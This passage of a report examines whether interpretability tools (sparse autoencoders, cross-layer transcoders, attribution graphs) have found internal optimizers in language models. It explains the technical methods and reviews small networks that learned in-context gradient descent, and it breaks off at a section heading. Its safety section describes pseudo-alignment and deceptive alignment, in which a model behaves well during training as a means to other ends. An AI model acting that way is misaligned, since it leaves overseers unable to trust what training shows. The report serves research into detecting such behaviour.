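# Have sparse autoencoders and cross-layer transcoders found an internal optimizer in frontier language models?

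## What would count as an internal optimizer

A large language model is a neural network that takes a passage of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. These probabilities depend on the network's weights, which are billions of numbers set by a training procedure called gradient descent rather than by a programmer. Gradient descent starts from random weights, measures how badly the network predicts real text, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. Training is therefore a search through the possible settings of the weights for one that predicts text well.

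An internal optimizer, or mesa-optimizer, is a trained network, or part of one, that searches among candidates for those that score well on an objective it represents internally. Training could produce one without anyone designing it, simply because it helps. Researchers have had shared terms for this possibility since 2019, but at first they had hardly any way to check for it. Their tools now include sparse autoencoders and cross-layer transcoders, which split a model's internal activity into parts that people can often name. Whether these tools have found an internal optimizer depends a good deal on the definition, which people disagree about.

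### The 2019 definition

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent and ordinary planning algorithms both qualify. The algorithm that does the training is called the base optimizer, and the criterion it applies is the base objective. If the trained network is itself an optimizer, it is called a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is used as the opposite of "meta", to mean one level below), and the criterion it uses to choose among its own options is the mesa-objective. Programmers specify only the base objective. The mesa-objective is whatever criterion happened to produce good scores in training.

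"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives a bottle cap as an example of something its definition excludes. The cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no algorithm. Its designer did the optimizing, by searching through possible shapes. Image classifiers generally don't count either, because although training tunes them to make few errors, they then map images to labels without searching for anything. The term "internal optimizer" describes the kind of algorithm a network runs and doesn't imply that there is an agent inside it.

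That makes the question one about internals. An observer can always infer some objective from what a system does, which Hubinger and colleagues call its behavioral objective. Even the bottle cap has one, so having one doesn't make a system an optimizer. Evan Hubinger explained this focus on internals on the podcast AXRP (2021). One network might search for good actions while another applies a collection of heuristics, and the two could produce the same results on everything seen in training, though they may act very differently afterwards. Telling them apart from their training behaviour is therefore impossible without looking inside the networks.

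The 2019 paper also warns that it would be hard to judge whether a given model is a mesa-optimizer, because "optimizer" has no general and precise definition and researchers could read little from a network's internals at the time. Later discussions tend to skip this warning.

### Would training produce one?

Hubinger and colleagues expected internal optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and gave a small model of why. They measure optimization in bits, one bit for each halving of the space of possible policies. Suppose the training procedure has P bits to spend and the environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Training can spend its bits on tuning behaviour directly, in which case it must divide them among all N situations. Or it can spend f(x) of them on building a network that performs x bits of optimization by itself, afresh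 in whatever situation it meets. The total that reaches each situation is then

(P − f(x)) / N + x

and training does best by choosing the x that makes this largest. If each further bit of run-time search costs more than the last, the best point lies where the next bit would cost N bits of training effort. With one situation, run-time search is worth buying only while it costs less than direct tuning. With a million situations almost any price is worth paying. They call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, which it is, but the direction is plausible: variety favours search. They add that a short search procedure can stand in for a very long list of specific answers, and that a system which predicts human behaviour may need something like human planning to do it. Language models learn from enormously varied text written by people who plan.

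There are also concrete reasons to doubt that training produces internal search. Ivan Vendrov, in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, argues that training should favor direct rules because a network has a fixed amount of computation and search uses computation and memory wastefully. NicholasKees and janus (2022), in *Searching for Search*, describe limits specific to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Information in a transformer moves upward through a fixed stack of layers, which limits the number of sequential steps in one prediction. A layer also can't call itself, so if a search needs the same evaluation routine five times in a row, the network has to learn five copies of it at different depths.

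Theory doesn't settle the matter, but training is known to be able to produce search in a small network with a design better suited to it. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found mechanisms analogous to parts of a classic search algorithm in a recurrent network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Slides titled *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans* call that network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer.

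### Why the answer matters for safety

Hubinger and colleagues call a system pseudo-aligned when its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective on past data but departs from it elsewhere. In their example, a maze-running program is rewarded for reaching a door, and every door in the training mazes is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" fit the training equally well, so in a maze with blue doors and scattered red objects, the program may competently make its way to a red object instead of a door. An ordinary failure to generalize would make the program navigate badly, but here it keeps its skill and pursues the wrong objective, and the training record may give no sign of the problem. In a worse variant, which they call deceptive alignment, the system models the training process and behaves well during it as a means to some other end.

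Their loose analogy is evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success and produced brains that pursue other things, sometimes by deciding against children.

An internal optimizer would also give engineers something specific to modify. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed finding the model's own internal concept for what people want from it, such as the user's intention, then finding the search process and rewiring it to aim at that concept. If this worked, engineers would set the learned objective directly, which would close the gap between it and the trained objective. The plan assumes that the model has concepts close enough to human ones and contains a search whose target can be changed. Wentworth grants that either assumption could fail, that choosing the right target remains unsolved, and that the scheme isn't robust enough to try on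 a superintelligence.

Most of the criticism in the comments under his post concerned the second assumption. One reader doubted that the systems people worry about will contain such a search. A model might compare ten plans, or a million, but this reader thought most of the intelligence would lie in how it came up with them, which replacing the final criterion wouldn't change. Another brought up Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with heuristics built for winning. If its goal were changed to keeping as many pawns as possible, its search would still run, but its heuristics and table of solved endgames would become useless. Wentworth replied, in the thread and in the follow-up *What's General-Purpose Search*, that good heuristics mostly reflect the environment and not the goal. For example, straight-line distance helps in planning a road trip between almost any two towns. Nobody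 knows whether a language model is more like the chess example, which seems to support the critics, or the road trip example, which seems to support Wentworth.

### Search or steering

Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, questions whether an optimizer has to search, and distinguishes two kinds of process. A selection process can try many options, gets feedback on how good each is, and outputs one. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets a single path through the world and has to steer as it goes, and it may do no searching. Demski observes that the 2019 definition covers selection and excludes control. He doubts that this was obviously right, since a powerful controller with no internal search could still steer the world strongly toward bad outcomes. He doesn't claim that either kind is the true meaning of "optimizer".

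Alex Flint goes further in *The ground of optimization* (2020) and does not treat the optimizer as separate from what it optimizes. He defines an optimizing system as a whole physical system, including both, that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations to a small set of target configurations, even when disturbed along the way. A tree in fertile soil qualifies because it keeps growing toward full size if it loses a branch. The bottle cap does not qualify, because water moved outside the bottle does not tend to go back in. A feed-forward network that recognizes faces does not qualify either.

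Three devices show how much the definitions differ. Flint does not analyze a thermostat or a lookup table, so the verdicts on those in the right-hand column are inferred from his definition.

| Device | Searches internally (the 2019 definition) | Steers toward a target (control, or an optimizing system) |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No. It compares one reading with one setting and follows a fixed rule. | Yes. The room returns to the set temperature after someone opens a window. |
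| Chess engine with tree search | Yes. It examines many lines of play, scores them and picks the best. | Yes. It drives the game toward won positions against an opponent who resists. |
| Lookup table holding a strong move for every chess position | No. It retrieves a stored entry. | Yes, when it plays. Its games go the same way as the engine's. |

The two views disagree about the table of moves. An opponent could not distinguish its play from the engine's, so on the steering view the table is as much an optimizer as the engine is. On the strict view it is no more an optimizer than a bottle cap is, because an earlier search filled in its entries and the table itself does no searching. Hubinger and colleagues take the same position on tabular models, which learn a separate output for every input and which, they write, "will never be a mesa-optimizer".

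There is a good case that steering is what matters for danger. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) partly concedes this in a footnote, which says it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent objectives the paper worries about. But steering is a poor guide to what to look for inside a network. As NicholasKees and janus note, an image classifier takes a huge variety of noisy pictures and narrows them, layer by layer, to one label. If we apply Flint's definition to the network's internals, that looks like convergence on a small target, though hardly anyone thinks it is the kind of optimization at issue. This report uses the strict definition from here on because tools that read activations can test for candidates and scores.

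### Five questions for every case

This report uses the five questions below to make the strict definition testable by experiment. They are its own working test, not an established standard. The first three spell out the 2019 definition, and the last two add properties that familiar search algorithms share and that make search worth worrying about.

1. **Does the network represent a target?** Some identifiable part of its activity should stand for what the process is after, and altering that part should alter the outcome.
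2. **Does it represent several candidates?** One intended word, held in advance, is a plan. A search needs rivals to it, whether the network holds them side by side or takes them one after another.
3. **Does it score the candidates against the target, and does the score decide?** It isn't enough that several options are active and one of them wins.
4. **Does the process repeat, or follow consequences several steps ahead?** A filter that passes once over a short list is search of a very weak kind.
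5. **Does the same machinery serve when the target changes?** If so, Wentworth's proposal has something to work on. If each target has its own separate circuitry, a large set of learned rules explains the behaviour as well.

"Candidates" should be read broadly. In *What's General-Purpose Search*, Wentworth argues against picturing search as listing whole plans and discarding the bad ones. A person planning a trip to the shops first finds a free hour in the calendar, which rules out most possible trips without considering any of them. A network might likewise search over constraints or parts of plans, and an investigator who looked only for complete answers would miss it.

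The third question needs a stricter definition, because every language model ends each prediction by giving a probability to each token in its vocabulary. A commenter under the sceptical essay *searching for searching for search* calls this a kind of search. Its author replies that the distribution over tokens is the real output, and that producing one distribution requires no search. That seems right, since an image classifier also gives a number to every label without needing to search. Evidence for an internal optimizer would have to show that the model computes the probabilities by checking options against a represented objective, rather than from a learned association between input and output.

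The five questions separate the three devices less neatly than the yes-or-no table did. The lookup table fails all five, because the aim of winning shaped its entries but appears nowhere in it. The chess engine passes four and, if the Stockfish objection holds, part of the fifth. The thermostat passes three: its dial represents a target, turning the dial sets a new target that the same mechanism serves, and it runs in a loop for as long as it has power. It fails only the second and third questions, about candidates and scoring, and *searching for searching for search* raises the possibility of treating "up" and "down" as its two candidates. So showing that a language model represents a goal, and that its output follows when researchers swap the goal, puts the model roughly level with a thermostat. The questions about candidates and scoring therefore matter most.

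The same essay argues that a transformer has so few steps available that it would have to approximate search by stacking heuristics, and that any definition broad enough to cover every such approximation is too broad to use. The five questions are therefore narrower, and can miss a search unlike any that people have designed.

### One forward pass or many tokens

A language model produces one token per forward pass, a single run from input to prediction, and then runs again with the new token added to the text. Optimization could happen within one pass or across many. *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Niklasson et al.) uses "mesa-optimization" to mean a learned process that runs within the forward pass. That process would have to fit under the cap on sequential steps, and its steps would not appear in the text.

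Optimization over many tokens is much easier to get than optimization within a single forward pass. If a user asks a chatbot to list ten options, rate each by some criterion and choose one, the candidates and scores appear in the text. A model that writes a long chain of thought before answering can do this unprompted, with as many steps as it has room to write. Each forward pass might use only heuristics while the whole sequence amounts to a search, and changing the request changes the target. The two scales interact, because later passes can use activations that earlier ones computed, and a plan formed at one token may shape many that follow.

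Sparse autoencoders and transcoders work on activations, so most of what researchers have learned with them concerns the forward pass. This report focuses on those findings and covers search across written tokens only where researchers have applied the tools to it.

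## How sparse autoencoders and cross-layer transcoders read a model

Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes a particular text. Unlike the weights, they change with every input. In a transformer most of them feed into one structure. The model first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, which is a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and every layer then adds something to that vector. The running total at each token position is the residual stream. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer as two additions:

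x′ = x + attention(x, and the residual streams of the tokens before it)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final token into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the logits into probabilities.

Only attention moves information from one token position to another. An attention layer contains several heads. At each token, a head computes a weight for every token so far, and these weights are called its attention pattern. The head then linearly transforms the residual stream at each of those tokens and adds the results, scaled by the weights, to the residual stream at the current token. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each token separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, passes the sum through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by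 the result, back to the stream.

### Why neurons are the wrong unit

A typical neuron in a language model responds to many unrelated things, so trying to interpret the model by working out what each neuron responds to mostly fails. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) starts from two hypotheses that would explain why neurons behave this way. The first is that networks represent a concept as a direction in the space of their activations. The second, superposition, is that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular to each other.

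For example, a flat plane has only two perpendicular directions, but it can represent three concepts if their arrows point 120 degrees apart. When the first concept is active at strength 1, its detector reads 1 and the other two read −0.5, which a unit that ignores negative values turns into zero. If two concepts are active together, their detectors each read only 0.5, so the arrangement works less well the more often concepts coincide. Most concepts rarely coincide in text, so a network can pack in a great many of them with little interference. This makes the network harder to read, because neither axis of the plane belongs to a single concept. If the axes are neurons, each neuron responds to a mixture of concepts.

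### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo this packing. It is a small separate network that researchers train on recorded activations, leaving the language model itself unchanged. Let x be one activation vector, such as the residual stream at one token. The encoder computes how active each feature is:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the direction that the SAE checks for feature i, the dot product measures how far x points that way, bᵢ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' own directions dᵢ, each scaled by its activity, plus a constant vector c:

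x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts all of these to minimize, on average over many activations,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases in proportion to the strength of each active feature and is weighted by λ. Each feature's strength is multiplied by ‖dᵢ‖, the length of its decoder vector, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to compensate. There are far more features than dimensions in x, so each concept can in principle have its own feature, and the penalty favors descriptions that use few features at a time. The loss doesn't measure what a feature means, so researchers label features afterwards by looking at the passages of text that activate each one most.

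In 2023 Anthropic's interpretability team showed that SAEs could extract interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, but it was unclear whether the method would work on a model people actually used. Templeton and colleagues tested it on Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized production model. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway up the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. That left roughly 12 million in use.

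Many of these features had clear meanings. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, including in pictures, though the SAE was trained only on activations from text. For this feature and three others, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, compare about a thousand activations of each with the feature's label. Strong activations matched the labels well, while weak ones tended to occur on related things, such as other San Francisco landmarks. They found it harder to measure how reliably a feature fires when its concept is present. Finding a feature is therefore better evidence that the model represents a concept than failing to find one is evidence that it doesn't.

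"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports features for deception and power-seeking, but cautions against reading much into their existence, since a model can represent lying without being inclined to lie. The same caution applies to the search for an internal optimizer, because a feature that fires on text about goals may only help the model understand that text.

An SAE gives a list of the features active at each token, with their strengths. It does not show how one feature produces another. Suppose one SAE describes the activations before an MLP layer and a second describes those after it. A feature in the first influences a feature in the second through thousands of neurons, and how strongly each neuron passes on the influence depends on what else is in the input. Researchers can measure the influence on a given text, but the result may hold only for that text. Dunefsky and colleagues give the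 example of a feature for Polish surnames that matters for some later feature. Researchers can't tell from one sentence whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames sometimes fail to.

### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder gets around this by replacing the MLP layer. It has the same form as an SAE, an encoder followed by a decoder with a sparsity penalty, but its training target is different. An SAE takes in x and tries to return x. A transcoder takes in the MLP's input and tries to return the MLP's output, so Dunefsky and colleagues train it to minimize

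‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ(x)

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output and zᵢ(x) is the activity of its feature i. Once transcoders stand in for the MLPs, the direct influence of an earlier feature on a later one at the same token is simple to compute. It is the earlier feature's activity multiplied by the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. The activity depends on the text. The dot product doesn't, so it describes a connection that holds for every input.

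Transcoder features seem to be at least as easy to interpret as SAE features. In a blind test, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 from an SAE. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) found a clearer advantage with automated scoring. They gave a language model a written explanation of each feature and had it identify which texts activated that feature. For one small model's features, it was 79% accurate with transcoders and 70% with SAEs. Inserting the transcoder into the small model raised that model's prediction error by 1.23%, slightly more than the 1.10% for the SAE. A skip transcoder, which adds a linear shortcut from input to output, raised it by 0.73%.

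Ordinary transcoders handle each layer separately. Language models often preserve information by amplifying it across many layers, so these transcoders find the same concept repeatedly and produce long, repetitive descriptions. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) give the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", for which per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features. Their cross-layer transcoder (CLT) replaces such a chain with features that are computed once and contribute to many layers.

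The encoder of a CLT works as before. At layer ℓ it reads the residual stream x(ℓ) and computes the feature activities a(ℓ), using a function called JumpReLU that outputs zero unless its input exceeds a learned threshold. The difference is in the decoder:

ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ) a(1) + W(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here ŷ(ℓ) is the reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ, and W(k→ℓ) is the matrix of decoder vectors through which features at layer k write to layer ℓ. Layer 3's output, for example, is the sum of contributions from features at layers 1, 2 and 3. Every feature has one encoder vector and a separate decoder vector for each layer it can write to. The training loss adds up the squared errors of all layers and a sparsity penalty:

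Σ over ℓ of ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ over ℓ and i of tanh(c ‖Wᵢ(ℓ)‖ aᵢ(ℓ))

where y(ℓ) is the true MLP output, Wᵢ(ℓ) strings together all the decoder vectors of feature i at layer ℓ, and λ and c are constants chosen by the researchers. The function tanh levels off at 1, so the penalty comes close to counting active features, and a very active feature costs little more than a moderately active one.

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model released in October 2024. The largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%. For the 18-layer model, a CLT with 10 million features and 88 active per token had an error of 11.5%. With that CLT in place of its MLPs, the 18-layer model made the same top prediction as the original on half of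 a set of test prompts. This set left out easy cases by including only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

Outside groups can now train CLTs at a smaller scale. In *CLT-Forge* (2026), Draye, Palit and colleagues trained one for Llama-3.2-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, in 17 hours on one machine with eight GPUs. Researchers still use per-layer transcoders as well, for instance in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026).

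### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph describes how active features led to one output on one prompt. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues first replace the model's MLP layers with CLT features to get what they call a replacement model. This only approximates the original model, and its errors accumulate from layer to layer, so the researchers make two adjustments for each prompt they study.

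Researchers freeze the attention patterns by running the original model on the prompt, recording the weights that each head gave to each token, and treating those weights as constants. They do the same with the denominators that rescale the residual stream between layers. Feature activations still have thresholds, but everything between one feature and the next is now linear, so influences add up. The graph can therefore show what information a head moved, but not why the head attended where it did. For a prompt that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off at "Aunt", the graph shows that the prediction "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not how the model picked out that word.

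*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later filled part of this gap. Before a final rescaling, a head's attention score is a product of the residual streams at the attending position and the position it attends to. If each residual stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, and the largest pairs explain the attention. In the Aunt Sally case, these pairs included features on the "Sally" token for the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed those features in the relevant heads, the model guessed generic aunts' names instead. Their method used SAEs at every layer, so it did not have the linear steps through MLPs that transcoders provide.

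The other adjustment adds error nodes. At each layer and token, an error node holds the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction. In the graph, this node can influence later features but has no inputs and no interpretation. With errors added and attention frozen, the activations and output of this "local" replacement model exactly match the original model's on that prompt. The match is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way.

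The nodes of the graph are then the token embeddings, the active features, the error nodes and the likeliest outputs. Each edge measures how much one node directly contributed to another. For a source feature s and a target feature t,

A(s→t) = aₛ × Σ over ℓ of dₛ(ℓ) · J(ℓ) eₜ

where aₛ is the source's activity, dₛ(ℓ) is the vector it writes to layer ℓ, and eₜ is the target's encoder vector. J(ℓ) is the linear map that links what the source writes at layer ℓ to what the target reads, taking in the frozen attention heads along the way. The sum runs over every layer from the source's own up to the last one below the target.

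For example, suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions, with a source feature at layer 1 and a target feature at layer 3 on the same token. If we ignore attention and rescaling, J changes nothing. The source has activity 3, and its decoder vectors are (0.6, 0.1) for layer 1 and (0.2, 0.3) for layer 2, which add up to (0.8, 0.4). The target's encoder vector is (1, −0.5). The dot product of the summed vector and the encoder vector is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the edge weight is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8.

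Suppose the target also receives 0.5 from a token embedding, 0.4 from an error node and −0.7 from another feature, bringing its total input to 2.0. If its threshold is 1.5, it switches on with an activity of 2.0. Without the source, the total on this prompt would have been 0.2 and the target would have stayed off. If the source had been at an earlier token, and a single attention head had copied its output across unchanged with an attention weight of 0.25, the edge would have been a quarter as large, or 0.45.

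The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the next step is to prune it. The algorithm takes the absolute value of each edge's weight and scales the edges coming into each node so that they sum to 1. It then measures each node's influence by adding up the strength of every path from that node to the output. By default it keeps the nodes that carry about 80% of the total influence, then the edges that carry about 98% of what remains. This cuts the number of nodes roughly tenfold and the number of edges roughly 500-fold.

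Hundreds of nodes may still be left, and researchers group similar ones by hand into "supernodes". In one graph, three features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. The model was completing an acronym, so only the word's first letter mattered, and the researchers treated the three features as one. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic grouping but found no method that worked in every case. The simplified diagrams in papers therefore depend on human judgment about which features belong together and what to call them.

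The graph describes the replacement model, so the last step is to test it on the original model. Researchers change the activity of a group of features, often to the negative of its normal value, insert the result into the original model up to a chosen layer, and let the later layers run. With attention frozen, the effect of one feature on the next is nearly guaranteed by how the edge was calculated, so confirming it is uninformative. Researchers learn more by checking whether the effects further along, and especially the model's output, change as the graph predicts. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of removing the first feature. That is high enough to make the graphs a useful source of hypotheses, but a fair number of individual edges could be wrong.

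### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) introduces the method with a prompt given to Claude 3.5 Haiku: "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model correctly continues with "Austin". A person would probably reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model might do the same within its forward pass, or it might have memorized that Dallas and Austin appear together in sentences like this one.

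In the graph, features for Dallas activate a group of features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that pushes the model to name a capital city. Both groups raise the probability of "Austin", partly through a group of "say Austin" features. A direct edge also runs from Dallas to "say Austin". We would expect this shortcut if the model had memorized the answer, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the shortcut operates alongside the two-step route through Texas.

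They tested the graph by suppressing one group of features at a time. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals instead. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but had little effect on the Texas features. When they suppressed "say a capital" itself, the model continued with something that wasn't a capital.

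The most persuasive test replaced the features for one state with those for another. Lindsey and colleagues ran a second prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A model relying only on the shortcut should have kept answering "Austin", because the prompt still said Dallas. The swap doesn't show how much each route normally contributes, because the researchers choose how strongly to alter the features. When they swapped in features for places that aren't US states, they sometimes had to use a stronger intervention to change the answer.

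The Dallas example is one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The example shows hidden intermediate reasoning, but there is little reason to call it search. Two groups of features each raise a set of words, and "Austin" is the word that both raise. One could describe the capitals as candidates and Texas as the test they have to pass, but nothing in the graph looks like a step that evaluates Sacramento or Boston and scores them below Austin. Ameisen and colleagues found something similar when Haiku added 36 and 59, and they describe the features involved as heuristics and lookup tables. One pathway computed the last digit, 5, another computed an approximate sum, near 92, and together they favored 95.

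### What the tools could show about an optimizer

SAEs mainly help answer the first two of the five questions from the previous section, which concern what the network represents. A feature that stays active throughout a task might represent the task's target, and steering that feature would show whether the outcome depends on it. An SAE can also show that several options are active at the same time, but it can't show on its own that they compete, since features for Austin and Sacramento would both be active on a text that only mentions the two cities.

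The third question is whether the model scores its options and chooses based on the scores. This is a question about cause and effect inside the model, so answering it requires a graph and interventions. The most convincing finding would be features that track how well each option meets the target, receive input from both the option and the target, and determine which option the model chooses. Intervening on the target should then change the scores and reverse the choice. Strong edges from the target to the chosen option would not be enough, because the Dallas graph has such edges from Texas to Austin. If the comparison took place in attention, an ordinary graph would show only its result, and researchers would need the pairwise method of Kamath and colleagues to see the comparison itself.

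The order of the edges helps with the fourth question, about repeated steps and looking ahead. A graph could in principle show the model proposing an option, evaluating it and revising it at successive depths. A CLT may be the wrong choice for this because it merges repeated stages into one feature, as it did with Copenhagen. Per-layer transcoders keep the stages separate, but their graphs are messier.

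The fifth question is whether the same machinery works when the target changes. A single graph can't answer this alone because it covers only one prompt, but researchers can compare graphs for prompts with different targets, or transplant features from one prompt to another. They can also inspect the connections between features directly, since these don't depend on the prompt. However, Ameisen and colleagues found most of these connections hard to interpret, partly because two features can be strongly connected even if they never fire together. The California swap was a modest success for transplanting, since the machinery for naming a capital worked for a new state. But the researchers changed which entry the model looked up, not a standard by which it judged its options.

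## Small networks in which search or learning was found

Researchers have found learned optimization or planning in a few networks that were small or specialised enough to check in detail. None is a large language model, but these cases show what good evidence for an internal optimizer looks like and how hard it is to get, even when the network plays a board game with known rules.

The main evidence came from methods older than SAEs and transcoders. Researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a particular piece of information from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers used activation patching, in which they copy some activations from a run on one input into a run on another and see whether the output changes. In the simplest networks, they could also read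 the algorithm from the weights.

### Gradient descent inside a forward pass

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt while their weights stay the same, which is called in-context learning. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proposed that a transformer can do this by running gradient descent on the examples during its forward pass. They tested this on linear regression. Each prompt contained several pairs (x, y) that followed a hidden rule y = Wx, then a new x, and the network had to predict the missing y. The rule changed with every prompt, so memorizing one didn't help.

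They first worked out on paper how a single attention layer could carry out one step of gradient descent. The construction uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax function that ordinary attention uses to make its weights positive and add up to 1. For N examples, the squared error is

L(W) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (W xᵢ − yᵢ)²

and one gradient step with learning rate η changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (W xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

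The prediction for the new input, x_new, therefore changes by

ΔW x_new = −(η/N) Σᵢ (W xᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢ · x_new)

Each term in this sum multiplies an error on one example by a dot product that measures how similar that example's input is to the new one. Linear attention computes sums of the same form, in which each term multiplies a score comparing two tokens by a value taken from one of them. If the weights make the score xᵢ · x_new and the value W xᵢ − yᵢ, the layer performs the gradient step except for its sign, which the output stage can reverse.

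For example, a prompt might contain the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by the query x = 3. The rule is y = 2x, so the right answer is 6. W starts at 0 and η is 0.2. The attention scores are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, and the values are −2 and −4. The weighted sum is 3 × (−2) + 6 × (−4) = −30. Multiplying by η/N = 0.1 gives −3, and reversing the sign gives a prediction of 3. One step of ordinary gradient descent gives the same prediction, because ΔW = 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, which makes the rule y = x.

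The layer updates the example tokens in the same way, subtracting the predictions of y = x from their y entries, which change from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2. A second copy of the layer starts from these remainders and moves the prediction to 4.5, and a third moves it to 5.25. The layers compute only the effect of W on each token and never store W itself.

Training could still have found a different solution, so von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on prompts with ten examples each and compared it with one step of gradient descent on 10,000 new tasks. The predictions were almost identical. The weights also matched after the researchers corrected for a difference in scale, and a layer with weights halfway between the trained and constructed ones did equally well. When they drew inputs from a wider range than in training, the trained layer and gradient descent got worse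 by the same amount. This last result is persuasive because two different algorithms that agree on familiar inputs would have no particular reason to get worse by the same amount on unfamiliar ones.

The evidence is weaker for deeper networks. A five-layer network outperformed five steps of plain gradient descent. It matched a variant that also transforms the inputs between steps to correct for the curvature of the loss, but only after the researchers tuned two numbers per layer. The halfway test no longer worked with the simple scale correction.

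In their later work on mesa-optimization, von Oswald and colleagues moved closer to how language models learn. They trained transformers to predict the next element of a sequence that a simulated system generated, with new random dynamics for each sequence. To predict element t + 1, the network would have to find the linear rule Φ that best fits the earlier steps, which means minimizing

Lₜ(Φ) = Σ ½ ‖s(k+1) − Φ s(k)‖², summed over the steps k before t

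Von Oswald and colleagues found that the first attention layer learned to copy each element next to its successor, which gives the later layers input-output pairs like those in the regression task. Probes could then predict the next element more accurately from each successive layer. In a six-layer network with linear attention, 16 numbers per attention head could replace the original 3,200 with almost no loss in performance. In standard transformers with softmax attention, prediction error fell with sequence length almost exactly as it did for the theoretical algorithm. Three steps of the algorithm matched a three-layer network, and seven steps matched a seven-layer one. The researchers had tuned the algorithm to perform as well as possible, not to imitate the networks, so the tuning didn't force the match. But matching error curves are less direct evidence than matching weights.

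Read literally, the 2019 definition counts gradient descent as an optimizer, so the one-layer network and its deeper versions are good examples of mesa-optimizers. The target is present in the activations as errors on the examples. The candidates are successive versions of the rule, one per layer, and the errors determine how each version differs from the previous one. The network never ranks two rules. The process can repeat only up to the number of layers. The same weights are used for any set of examples, but the criterion is always squared error.

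This is still far from what people worry about, because the network optimizes a small predictive model, not a course of action, and its internal objective closely resembles its training objective. The two diverged slightly when von Oswald and colleagues gave the sequence-trained networks regression prompts, in which inputs and answers alternate. The first layer still paired every element with its neighbour, so it also paired each answer with the next, unrelated input. With n examples, this adds n − 1 false pairs to the objective. The later layers minimized the error over all the pairs, including the false ones, which made the predictions worse. This is a harmless example of an internal objective that fitted the training data but was slightly wrong on other data.

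The researchers call their result a toy model of mesa-optimization. It does not establish whether pretrained language models learn from their prompts in this way.

### Working back through a tree

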